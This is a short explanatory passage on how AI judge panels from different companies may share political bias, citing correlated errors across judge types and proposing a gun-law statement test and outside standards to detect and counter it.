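Political bias could survive in the same way. Judges from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and Americans see nearly all the popular chatbots as left-leaning. If the judges share a bias, adding more verdicts would only make a wrong score look more certain, as it does with human votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern, in which different types of AI judge made errors in the same places.

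Evaluators could test a panel for a shared bias by giving each judge the same budget summary with a statement either for or against stricter gun laws. If judges from every company gave higher scores after the same statement, adding more judges would not remove the bias. Evaluators could then keep such statements out of the judges' prompts. That would not work for an essay about gun laws, so they would need a standard from outside the panel, such as verified facts or human raters from both sides of the debate.
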